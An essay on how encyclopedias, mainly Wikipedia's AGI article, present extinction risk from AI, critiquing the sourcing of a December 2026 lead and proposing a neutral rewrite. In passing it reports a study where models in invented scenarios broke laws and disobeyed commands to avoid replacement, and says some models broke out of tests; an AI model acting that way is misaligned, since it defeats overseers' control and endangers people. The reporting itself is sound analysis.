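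The complaint about mockery is less true of academic papers than of public argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to record what the 163 papers that engaged seriously with both fields' concerns said about particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions recorded, the papers endorsed 71%, accepted 26% with conditions and contested just over 1%. These figures combine risks with remedies, cover only researchers who had chosen to engage with the other side, and leave out social media, where much of the quarrel takes place.

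## What encyclopedias have said about AGI and extinction

Some critics think public accounts exaggerate the danger of AGI, and others think they play it down. Wikipedia's article on AGI has given grounds for both complaints. In 2012 or soon after, a reader searched the article for mentions of danger and found none. On 5 December 2026, the article's lead stated that "most scientists believe that AGI represents an existential risk", and the footnote cited a campaign group's report on public opinion. For part of the time in between, editors described the risk as disputed.

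### From silence to "Contention exists"

A reader found no mention of danger in "Strong AI", the Wikipedia article that people then reached by looking up AGI. The reader raised this in a comment on LessWrong, under lukeprog's *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2 June 2012). They said they had only searched the article's text, and asked whether a book, magazine or newspaper had covered the danger, because a self-published source would not be acceptable. Another user suggested Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* and reported having added a mention of the danger to the article.

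This addition came from the same small circle that had developed the warning, but a chapter in a university press book was a fair source for any editor to cite.

In 2015 and 2016, Wikipedia editors argued about a separate article on existential risk from AGI. On its talk page, where editors discuss changes, they disagreed about whether the idea was fringe, whether the article left out criticism, whether somebody had canvassed for support, and what the title should be.

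On Wikipedia, a fringe idea is one that departs far from the mainstream view in its field. In 2015, an editor could have found respectable evidence both for and against calling extinction from AGI a fringe idea. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had reported scepticism about loss of control in 2009, but by January 2015 leading researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter on keeping AI beneficial. The letter showed that the mainstream had started to treat the control of advanced AI as a subject for research, though it was too mild to show that the signatories expected a catastrophe.

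Editors probably found criticism harder to find than support, whatever their intentions. Bostrom had written a book on the danger, while a researcher who thought the idea silly had little reason to write more than a remark. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is a single sentence. An editor who summarised the published material in proportion to its length would therefore have produced a one-sided article, even if most researchers agreed with Ng.

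Canvassing means recruiting sympathetic people to a discussion to sway it. The exchange on LessWrong was not clearly canvassing, since the commenter asked for a source, not votes. But it shows how a request on a forum of like-minded people can change an encyclopedia article within a few replies.

The dispute over the title mattered because a title has no room to express doubt. The 2023 title, "Existential risk from artificial general intelligence", implies that everyone agrees the risk exists, so the article's first sentence has to explain that it is a hypothesis. By December 2026 the title ended in "artificial intelligence" instead, which covers misuse and gradual disempowerment better because neither requires AGI.

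In March 2023, the month of the open letter calling for a pause, a reader asked on the talk page of Wikipedia's AGI article why adding existential risk to the opening had been called disruptive. The complaint shows that the place of extinction in the lead was already contentious before most of that year's public warnings. On Wikipedia, "disruptive" refers to an editor's conduct, such as repeatedly restoring text that others have removed, so the label doesn't prove that other editors considered the risk unimportant.

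That year, editors of another article, "AI safety", discussed an undisclosed tie between one of its contributors and an advocacy organisation. Wikipedia lets people with such ties take part but expects them to disclose them so that other editors can check their changes more carefully. A contributor with an undisclosed tie may still write accurate sentences, but readers and fellow editors are misled when they take a campaigner's choice of emphasis for a neutral one.

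In 2024 and 2025, the lead of the AGI article included a short passage that began "Contention exists". According to the passage, many AI experts wanted reducing the risk of human extinction to be a global priority, while others thought AGI was too remote to present such a risk.

This was a reasonable summary in 2024, but the only sceptical objection it included was that AGI was far away, which progress in AI soon made much less convincing. Editors could have replaced it with an objection that has held up better, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can limit what a capable system can access, but by December 2026 the lead contained no objections.

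### The lead on 5 December 2026

The lead begins with a conventional definition, in which AGI "matches or surpasses human capabilities across most or all cognitive tasks". It then mentions science fiction, superintelligence and the companies that want to build AGI. The next four sentences are about danger and opposition and make up nearly half the lead's words.

The best-known claim is about what most scientists believe, but its cited source is a report on trends in public opinion that the Existential Risk Observatory published in April 2024. The Observatory surveys ordinary citizens, who live in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain according to *Polls and surveys*, a list by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

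Such a report can support a statement about public awareness, but not one about what most scientists think. If it repeats a finding about experts from another source, the editor should have cited that source.

The claim is also vague. "Represents an existential risk" could mean that catastrophe is likely or merely that its probability is above zero. Median estimates of 5% or 10% would support a claim close to the second meaning, but only about the AI researchers who answered surveys, not about scientists in general.

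The lead cites the same report for two more claims. One is that "most" people (the lead doesn't say which) expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because it will do AI research better than the top researchers. That reason doesn't follow from the lead's own definition. A system that only matches people at most tasks would count as AGI and might still be worse than the best researchers at AI research.

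The other claim is that AI experts "broadly believe" that reducing the risk of extinction or disempowerment should be "a leading global priority". This resembles the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement but is stronger in two ways. The signatories called for "a global priority", not a leading one, and the list of signatories doesn't show what experts who didn't sign believe. The older lead more cautiously attributed the view to many experts.

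According to the lead of the Wikipedia article, there is a "near-consensus" among AI experts that AGI will arrive by 2035, "unless action is taken to prevent its emergence". The source for the date is a March 2025 column by Kevin Roose in *The New York Times*. Wikipedia's footnote quotes the passage in which Miles Brundage, an independent policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, told Roose there was now a near-consensus that AGI would probably be built "this decade".

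An editor presented one man's impression as a fact about a profession, dropped the word "probably", moved the date back by about five years and added the condition about preventing it. Forecast timelines have shortened since then, and experts may well be closer to agreement now than when Brundage spoke, but a column written 21 months earlier cannot show that.

The simplest error is in the claim about protests. According to the lead, concern grew greatly in 2026, "with resulting large-scale protests". But the source for the protests, Gordon's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, was published in May 2024. It describes a "small but growing movement" that demonstrated in thirteen countries a week before the second global summit on AI. In London, about 20 people stood outside a government department. They wanted companies to stop developing new cutting-edge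 models until the models had been tested for safety.

The footnote may explain how this happened. It gives an archive date (28 September 2026) and an access date (23 November 2026) but no publication date, so the article looks recent. The editors cited the article for the protests, but in it Gordon also reported that machine-learning experts were "somewhat divided" about how risky further development was and that LeCun firmly disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, which counts against the editors' sentence about scientists.

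In March 2026, nearly 200 people gathered at Anthropic's headquarters to demand that Dario Amodei publicly commit to a pause, Futurism reported. That was about ten times as many as had protested in London two years earlier, though few people would call it large-scale. Bigger protests may have followed the warnings of September. If so, the lead needs a source that describes them.

Polls give better support to the last claim, that large majorities in America and Britain oppose AGI research and want a treaty to prevent it. But most of them asked about something else. The headlines of the two articles cited for public opinion, one from 2023 and one from 2025, refer to AI that is "smarter than humans" or "smarter than human". PauseAI's list includes these results:

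- In a YouGov poll, 74% of Britons wanted the government to prevent superhuman AI from being created quickly, and over 60% supported a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide.
- In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.
- In another survey, 62.9% supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans.

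None of these questions was about research into systems that are only as capable as people. The American figure of 64% also combines people who want superhuman AI never to exist with people who would accept it once it was shown to be safe. An accurate sentence would have been almost as striking, because the polls do show wide public support for restrictions on superintelligence.

Several of these problems would have been visible to anyone who read the rest of the article.

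| Subject | In the lead | Further down in the same article |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "Most scientists believe" in it | The thesis is "controversial"; LeCun and Ng object |
| Arrival of AGI | "Near-consensus" on 2035 | Recent surveys of AI researchers point to about 2040 |
| Public opinion | Large majorities oppose AGI research | Large majorities oppose the development of superintelligence |
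| Benefits | Not mentioned | Productivity, medical diagnosis, education, care of the elderly |

The article's section on existential risk is also broader than the lead. It covers futures in which people survive but a repressive government or the moral errors of the present become permanent. It includes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that the risks are a reason for "proceeding with due caution", not for abandoning AI. The body of the article describes the benefits before the risks, while the lead mentions no benefits.

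Wikipedia's editors record the date on which they consulted an online source, which gives a rough idea of when the passage was written. They consulted the Observatory's report and both articles on public opinion on 23 October 2026, about six weeks after Coxon's resignation. These dates suggest that the lead took this form soon after the September warnings, and that the claim about scientists may have been in place for about six weeks, although an editor can attach a new source to an old sentence.

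Nearly all the changes make the danger look more certain or the opposition larger. This fits the complaint that descriptions of AGI exaggerate the risk, but one version of one article is weak evidence of a general pattern. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so one person could have written most of that paragraph.

### A more cautious article on the same site

The lead's sentence about what most scientists believe links to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI, which is more cautious. That article opens with "It has been hypothesized", lists the subjects of debate, and includes LeCun's argument that a superintelligent machine would not want to preserve itself unless somebody programmed it to.

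One might expect the reverse, because people who worry about extinction have more reason to edit an article devoted to it, and the disputes of 2015 and 2016 were about that article. Those disputes may have helped, since a page that sceptics have challenged for years is likely to get more scrutiny than a recent paragraph elsewhere.

The article also has faults. In 2023, its first sentence described the hypothesis that progress in AGI *could* result in extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. The newer version describes the hypothesis that progress towards superintelligence *will* do so. Few people hold this stronger hypothesis. Carlsmith, for example, argued only for a risk.

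The lead also describes an Anthropic study from June 2025 in which models "in some circumstances" broke laws and disobeyed commands to avoid being replaced, even at the cost of human lives. The lead doesn't mention that the researchers invented the scenarios and that no real person was in danger. The study is still relevant to instrumental convergence, but a newcomer could easily think these events really happened.

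Later, the article reports that most of 2,778 researchers surveyed in August 2023 expected AGI by 2040. AI Impacts ran the survey of that size in October 2023, and its respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. This error also makes AGI look closer, and therefore more urgent, than the correct figure would.

### Encyclopedias that work differently

Britannica's general article on AI, by the philosopher B. J. Copeland, discussed AGI near the end in the version available in 2024, and focused on whether it is possible at all. Copeland called AGI "controversial and out of reach". This wording doesn't suggest that extinction is the main thing to know about AGI, but it is now badly out of date. GPT-6 Astra does research-level mathematics, so "out of reach" would inform a newcomer as poorly as Wikipedia's claim about most scientists.

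The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* covers the subject in Vincent Müller's 2020 entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. Müller discussed ten debates, beginning with privacy, manipulation, opacity and bias, and ending with superintelligence. In that last section, he first presented objections to the idea of a singularity, including that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single scale on which every agent has a place. He then wrote that superintelligence "may" lead to extinction, and explained why a system's preferences might conflict with human survival.

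Müller gave present harms the most prominent place, but his entry is on the ethics of AI, so it had to cover surveillance and biased decisions. An article on AGI has less reason to cover them, so where he placed extinction is not a direct model for Wikipedia's lead. His wording is easier to compare, because he presented extinction as a possibility, gave the reasoning behind the claim and did not report how many experts agree.

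Müller also signed his entry, so a reader who knows that he later co-wrote a critique of the argument for existential risk can take his views into account. Wikipedia's readers can look up who changed a sentence, but they often find only a pseudonym, which makes an editor's undisclosed ties hard to detect.

In October 2025, Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. Musk has warned about extinction since 2014 and also competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he has a stake in how the public sees both the danger and his rivals. Unlike the contributor to "AI safety", he has not hidden his connection to the encyclopedia. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok reviews, but they cannot edit the articles themselves.

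## How an encyclopedia should state a contested risk

Wikipedia already had rules against most of the faults in the lead of its AGI article in December 2026. An editor who followed every rule would still have faced hard choices, because the rules work best when reliable sources show how widely experts accept a claim, and the sources show this only roughly for extinction from AGI.

### What Wikipedia's rules require

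Neutral point of view is one of Wikipedia's five founding principles. The policy requires editors to explain the major points of view, "giving due weight for their prominence" (quoted in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, 2025). Prominence here means prominence in reliable published sources, not among editors or the public. A poll in which 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity can support a sentence about public opinion, but it doesn't justify giving the danger more space in the article. Placing a view too prominently or describing it in too much detail can also give it too much weight.

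Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, suggested a rough test in 2003. If most experts hold a view, editors should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, editors should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If only a tiny minority holds it, it doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own. The view that AI could plausibly cause extinction passes the test for a significant minority, since Hinton and Bengio hold it. So does the view that the danger is negligible, which LeCun holds. Reference works differ on how likely extinction is, so no estimate passes the test for a majority view.

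Extinction from AGI would not count as fringe under Wikipedia's guideline on fringe ideas (reproduced on another organisation's wiki as CAPipedia's *Fringe theories*), because the typical respondent in surveys of AI researchers puts the chance of an outcome that bad at 5%. An estimate of 99% is much further from what most researchers say, so an editor should present it as a minority view. A non-binding Wikipedia essay on what FRINGE is not argues that predictions about the future cannot be fringe because they have no scientific basis. This claim is too broad, since a prediction that the Sun will go out next year would contradict physics, and researchers can test parts of the argument about AI, such as how training shapes a system's goals.

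The guideline's more useful advice is that articles on disputed ideas should record how far the relevant academic community accepts them, and cite a source for this. Without such a source, editors should not present an idea as accepted or rejected. They also should not judge acceptance by a "restricted subset of specialists". Neither a poll of people who post on LessWrong nor one taken at an AI ethics conference would show what AI researchers think.

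A separate rule covers sentences that begin "Most scientists believe". Editors need a reliable source that directly states how many scientists hold the view. They may not count individual opinions themselves, so a list of a hundred professors who have warned of extinction would not be enough.

Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not bars editors from making predictions themselves, but lets them report forecasts "stated by reliable, expert sources" if they take care not to favour one point of view. It also allows articles on highly speculative events, such as the ultimate fate of the universe, when enough reliable sources discuss them. An article on AGI can therefore include forecasts of extinction, but it should name the forecaster and the date, and avoid sentences that begin "AGI will".

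An article's lead has to summarise the body, including any prominent controversy, and should not contain anything important that the body lacks. Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, people should not edit in their own interests or those of an employer, client or relative. Such a conflict is "a description of a situation", not a judgement of someone's integrity. The guideline would apply to an Anthropic engineer, a PauseAI employee and a scholar who wanted to cite their own paper against either of them.

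These rules are reasonable, but nobody can say with much confidence how often they produce neutral articles. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* notes that there has been surprisingly little rigorous research on the neutrality policy.

### False balance and false consensus

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from climate reporting. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers ran between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Another 35% included both but emphasised the human contribution, and about 6% emphasised doubt about that contribution. Scientists were much less divided than the coverage suggested, so a reporter could quote each side accurately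 and still mislead readers about what scientists thought.

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, objects to the concept of "false balance" itself. He argues that editors who invoke it are picking winners and losers, whatever the general population believes. The Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia’s neutrality?*, which is similarly hostile, dates the policy's discouragement of "undue weight" for discredited ideas to August 2005 and its use of "false balance" to August 2011. Sanger's objection is weak for climate change, because popular opinion about the atmosphere is no guide to the truth. It is stronger when editors declare a question settled without good evidence that experts have settled it.

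This quarrel matters less for AGI than it might seem, because the rule against false balance applies only where expert opinion is lopsided. Elsewhere, editors can follow the older part of the policy, which Sanger approves of. Sanger's *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* quotes the version from around 2026, in which Wikipedia still "aims to describe disputes, but not engage in them".

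False consensus is the opposite error, in which a writer presents an open dispute as settled. According to an article in Skeptic magazine, commentators and leaders often claim a consensus for their position without offering direct evidence, and people who disagree may no longer be seen as legitimate scientists. Excluding dissenters in this way can make agreement look much stronger than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers accept a claim and 40 reject it. If someone dismisses 30 of the 40 as unqualified, apparent agreement rises from 60% to 86%. In the debate about AGI, one person might count only alignment researchers as experts, and another might exclude everyone with ties to effective altruism.

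An article in The Journalist's Resource advises reporters to judge the level of agreement among experts from scientific organisations and peer-reviewed research, including studies that measure agreement directly. In the article, the researcher Merkley warns against asking experts about topics outside their field. An encyclopedia editor following this advice would rely on surveys of AI researchers and give little weight to the views of the physicist Stephen Hawking, except in a history of the debate.

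An editor writing about AGI can create false balance or false consensus, and either error can overstate or understate concern about the risk. Giving equal standing to the view that AI will probably kill everyone and the view that it probably won't would be false balance, because only about one AI researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome even a 25% chance in 2023. Pairing one researcher who wants more work on AI safety with one who doesn't would also be false balance, since 70% wanted society to give it higher priority. "Most scientists believe that AGI represents an existential risk" and "experts dismiss the danger" are both examples of false consensus.

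### Why climate change is a poor model

Encyclopedias now describe climate change without giving sceptics equal space, and people who want them to state the danger of AGI plainly sometimes point to this example. Editors who write about the climate, however, can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has published six rounds of assessments since 1990. Scientists write the assessments, and governments approve the summaries line by line. *Scientific consensus*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives the panel's work as an example of "significant scientific agreement", a high standard that requires the totality of the evidence to support a claim.

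The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, with experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its February 2026 edition describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to that edition, existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

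An encyclopedia could follow that wording closely, because it defines the danger and describes the disagreement without taking a side. The sentence about existing systems needs a date, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of tests a few months after the 2026 edition appeared. These reports also lack the IPCC's long record, and governments do not approve them line by line. They are good sources on how experts disagree, but they do not establish a consensus.

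Climate scientists can also compare a forecast from 1990 with thermometer readings from the decades that followed. Nobody can do that for human extinction, which has no base rate, meaning no record of how often it happens in similar cases. Humans have survived every technology so far, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

The experts disagree about the reasoning behind their estimates as well as the estimates themselves. Climate scientists share a physical account of how carbon dioxide warms the planet and argue mostly about amounts and effects. Field's survey found that AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems will have goals of their own and whether people could switch them off. Two researchers may both say 5% for unrelated reasons, so combining their answers does not produce a shared theory. One may give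 that figure because takeover seems improbable, and the other because takeover seems likely but people would probably recover from it.

The comparison with climate change is also flawed because the scientific consensus is that people are warming the planet, not that warming will end humanity. A comparable claim about AI would be that some models have taken steps their operators forbade. If investigators confirm such incidents, an encyclopedia can report them as facts and still treat the risk of extinction as disputed.

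### Whether a lead needs the risk at all

A definition of AGI does not need to mention the risk. Its purpose is to let readers tell which systems count as AGI, and knowing whether a system is dangerous does not help them do that. A narrow program that designs pathogens could be extremely dangerous, and a general system might be harmless.

The lead still has to mention the risk, because it is plainly among the subject's most prominent controversies. Governments have held summits about it, the heads of AI companies have signed a warning about it, and prominent scientists have changed careers because of it. Readers would find the lead of an article on nuclear power incomplete if it never mentioned accidents, even though the definition doesn't require them. The risk of AGI likewise belongs in the lead, after the definition and an account of what AGI might be used for, in a paragraph short enough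 to leave room for other topics.

It is harder to decide whether to state the risk as a fact, a hypothesis or a debate. The statement "AGI is an existential risk" is disputed even if "risk" means only a chance above zero, because a quarter of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly zero. Most readers will also take the statement to mean something stronger.

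"Hypothesis" is more accurate, and Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI uses the word in its opening. But a reader can't tell from the word whether nearly everyone in the field accepts the claim or hardly anyone does. It also suggests that scientists could run a decisive test, which nobody could do safely in this case.

Describing the debate is the best approach, provided the lead gives each side's main reason. "Experts disagree" could describe almost any subject. Readers learn far more if the lead explains that one group doubts developers can give AI the right goals, while another thinks people can control AI by restricting what it can access. The editor should also avoid implying that the article names everyone who disagrees. CAPipedia warns against this because few people write rebuttals of ideas they think are silly.

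### Probabilities, insiders and sudden news

An article's lead could list individual estimates, give a survey result or leave numbers out. A survey result is the best of these if the sentence includes the year, who was asked and what they estimated. Leaving numbers out is safer than listing individual estimates, but "some researchers" could then mean five people or half the field. Individual estimates are the worst choice because a range from below 0.01% to 99.9% shows only that somebody holds each view, and an editor can change the impression by adding or removing a name.

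The median is the fairest single figure, and editors should state it without wording that reassures or alarms readers, such as "only 5%" or "as high as 5%". Readers can decide for themselves whether a 5% chance of such a disaster is small.

Company employees are good sources for some claims. Hubinger can reliably report what he believes, and he is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He isn't an independent source on how dangerous or important his employer's technology is. His statements are more credible when they are awkward for his employer, as was his admission that it had no such plan. An executive's remark that the company's next model will be frighteningly powerful deserves less trust, because it may attract investors.

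The same standard has to apply to people who dismiss the danger. LeCun spent years working for Meta, which sells AI products. An article that mentions Hubinger's employer but not LeCun's would make one side look more independent than the other. Campaign groups also have interests, so the Existential Risk Observatory is a fair source for its own survey results but a poor one for their importance.

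Under Wikipedia's policy "What Wikipedia is not", editors may include recent developments but should not give breaking news special emphasis, and should try to write articles that won't quickly go out of date. An editor who followed the news closely in mid-September 2026 might have written that Congress was about to regulate catastrophic risk, but the main Senate bill stalled within weeks.

Editors can sensibly put new events in the body first, or in a separate article about the public debate, and change the lead only once later sources treat them as important, which could take months. They should act much faster when new evidence makes an existing sentence false, as it did with Britannica's description of AGI as "out of reach".

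### Four sentences for a lead

Here is one way to rewrite the risk passage in Wikipedia's AGI lead:

> Since 2023, AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned that AGI, or more capable systems it helps build, could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. They say this could happen because developers may fail to give such systems the intended goals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that people can keep control by limiting what AI systems can access. Critics including Timnit Gebru said in 2023 that such warnings divert attention from harm AI already does. In a 2023 survey, 15% of the AI researchers contacted replied. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

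Each choice in the passage rests on a rule and some evidence.

| Choice | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name Hinton and Bengio instead of writing "most scientists" | A claim about what most scientists think needs a source that directly states it | No survey shows that most scientists, or most AI researchers, think extinction likely |
| "AGI, or more capable systems" | Sources must support the exact statement | Morris and colleagues link most existential concerns to the top two of their five levels |
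| "Could" | Editors should not state contested claims as facts | The argument from misaligned goals shows at most that a catastrophe is possible |
| "Or permanently disempower humanity" | Sources must support the exact statement | The survey questions covered disempowerment or similarly bad outcomes as well as extinction |
| Narayanan and Kapoor as the main objectors | Due weight, and a preference for up-to-date sources | The older objection, that AGI is far away, has aged badly |
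| Attribute the charge of distraction | Describe disputes without joining them | Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction in readers, but nobody has properly tested it in governments |
| Give the median, the year and the response rate | Forecasts need expert sources, and statistics need context | Medians were 5% or 10%, while means ranged from 9% to 19.4% |
| Leave out company leaders and current employees | Prefer independent sources | Companies may gain from a reputation for powerful technology |
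| Leave out September 2026 | An encyclopedia is not a newspaper | Talks on the Senate bill stalled within weeks |

Before adding this passage to the lead, an editor would have to add Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and the survey's results on extinction to the body of the article, which covered neither. The passage is about 25 words longer than the one it would replace, which already took up nearly half the lead, so the editor should also expand the rest of the lead to cover AGI's possible benefits, its effects on work, and the dispute over whether it has already arrived. The proportions within the passage are reasonable, with 43 words for the warning, 37 for the two objections and 32 for the survey.

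Some of these choices are debatable. An editor might prefer LeCun to Narayanan and Kapoor because he is better known and the body already covers him. Another might include the one-sentence statement of 2023 because its signatories included many professors with no stake in an AI company. The rules allow either choice if the source supports the wording and the passage does not dominate the lead.

### How both sides would object

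Someone who thinks extinction is likely might object that the passage is too calm. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, yet the passage gives the figure last, after two objections. The survey also predates the models of 2026, and the passage leaves out the AI company employees who know those models best. If the warning is right, editors who wait for stronger evidence may never be able to correct the entry.

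The survey is old, and an editor should replace its figure as soon as a comparable one appears. Until then, the date lets readers see how old it is. The employees' views belong in the body, where there is room to explain who they work for and what they have seen. The first sentence is calm, but it already states that humanity could die out and gives the reason. More urgent wording would require the editor to decide how likely extinction is, which experts have not settled.

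The point about waiting is the strongest of these objections. Encyclopedias that follow expert opinion will be late whenever a minority turns out to be right. CAPipedia gives the example of continental drift, which scientists criticised heavily until plate tectonics supplied a mechanism. Accepting that idea decades late did little harm, but people could not accept a warning of extinction after the extinction had happened. Still, editors have no reliable way to tell in advance which minority is right, and many past predictions of the end of the world were wrong. They can name the people who hold the minority view and explain their argument well enough for readers to judge it, as the passage does.

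Someone who thinks the warning is a distraction would object that the passage still puts extinction first, gives it more words than either objection, and gives present harms only half a sentence. They would also point out that the survey had a low response rate and asked people to put a number on something nobody can measure. In their view, the passage also repeats the story that AI companies like to tell about themselves, because it treats AGI as something that may arrive and take over.

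The passage puts the warning before the objections because readers need to know what the warning is before they can understand an objection to it. It includes the response rate so that readers can discount the survey if they wish. Present harms deserve much more space in an encyclopedia than they get here, but most of that coverage should be in the articles on AI, algorithmic bias and surveillance, because the systems that cause those harms need not be general. The critics are right that people disagree about whether AGI should be a goal. That point belongs in the part of the lead about the companies that want to build AGI, where an editor could add that some researchers think the field should pursue other goals.

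Omitting the warning would break Wikipedia's rules even if the critics were right about its effects. Wikipedia covers ideas that reliable sources discuss at length, and the critics themselves have published a good deal about this one. Their evidence that the warning does harm would be a reason to describe that harm, with a source, in the same article.
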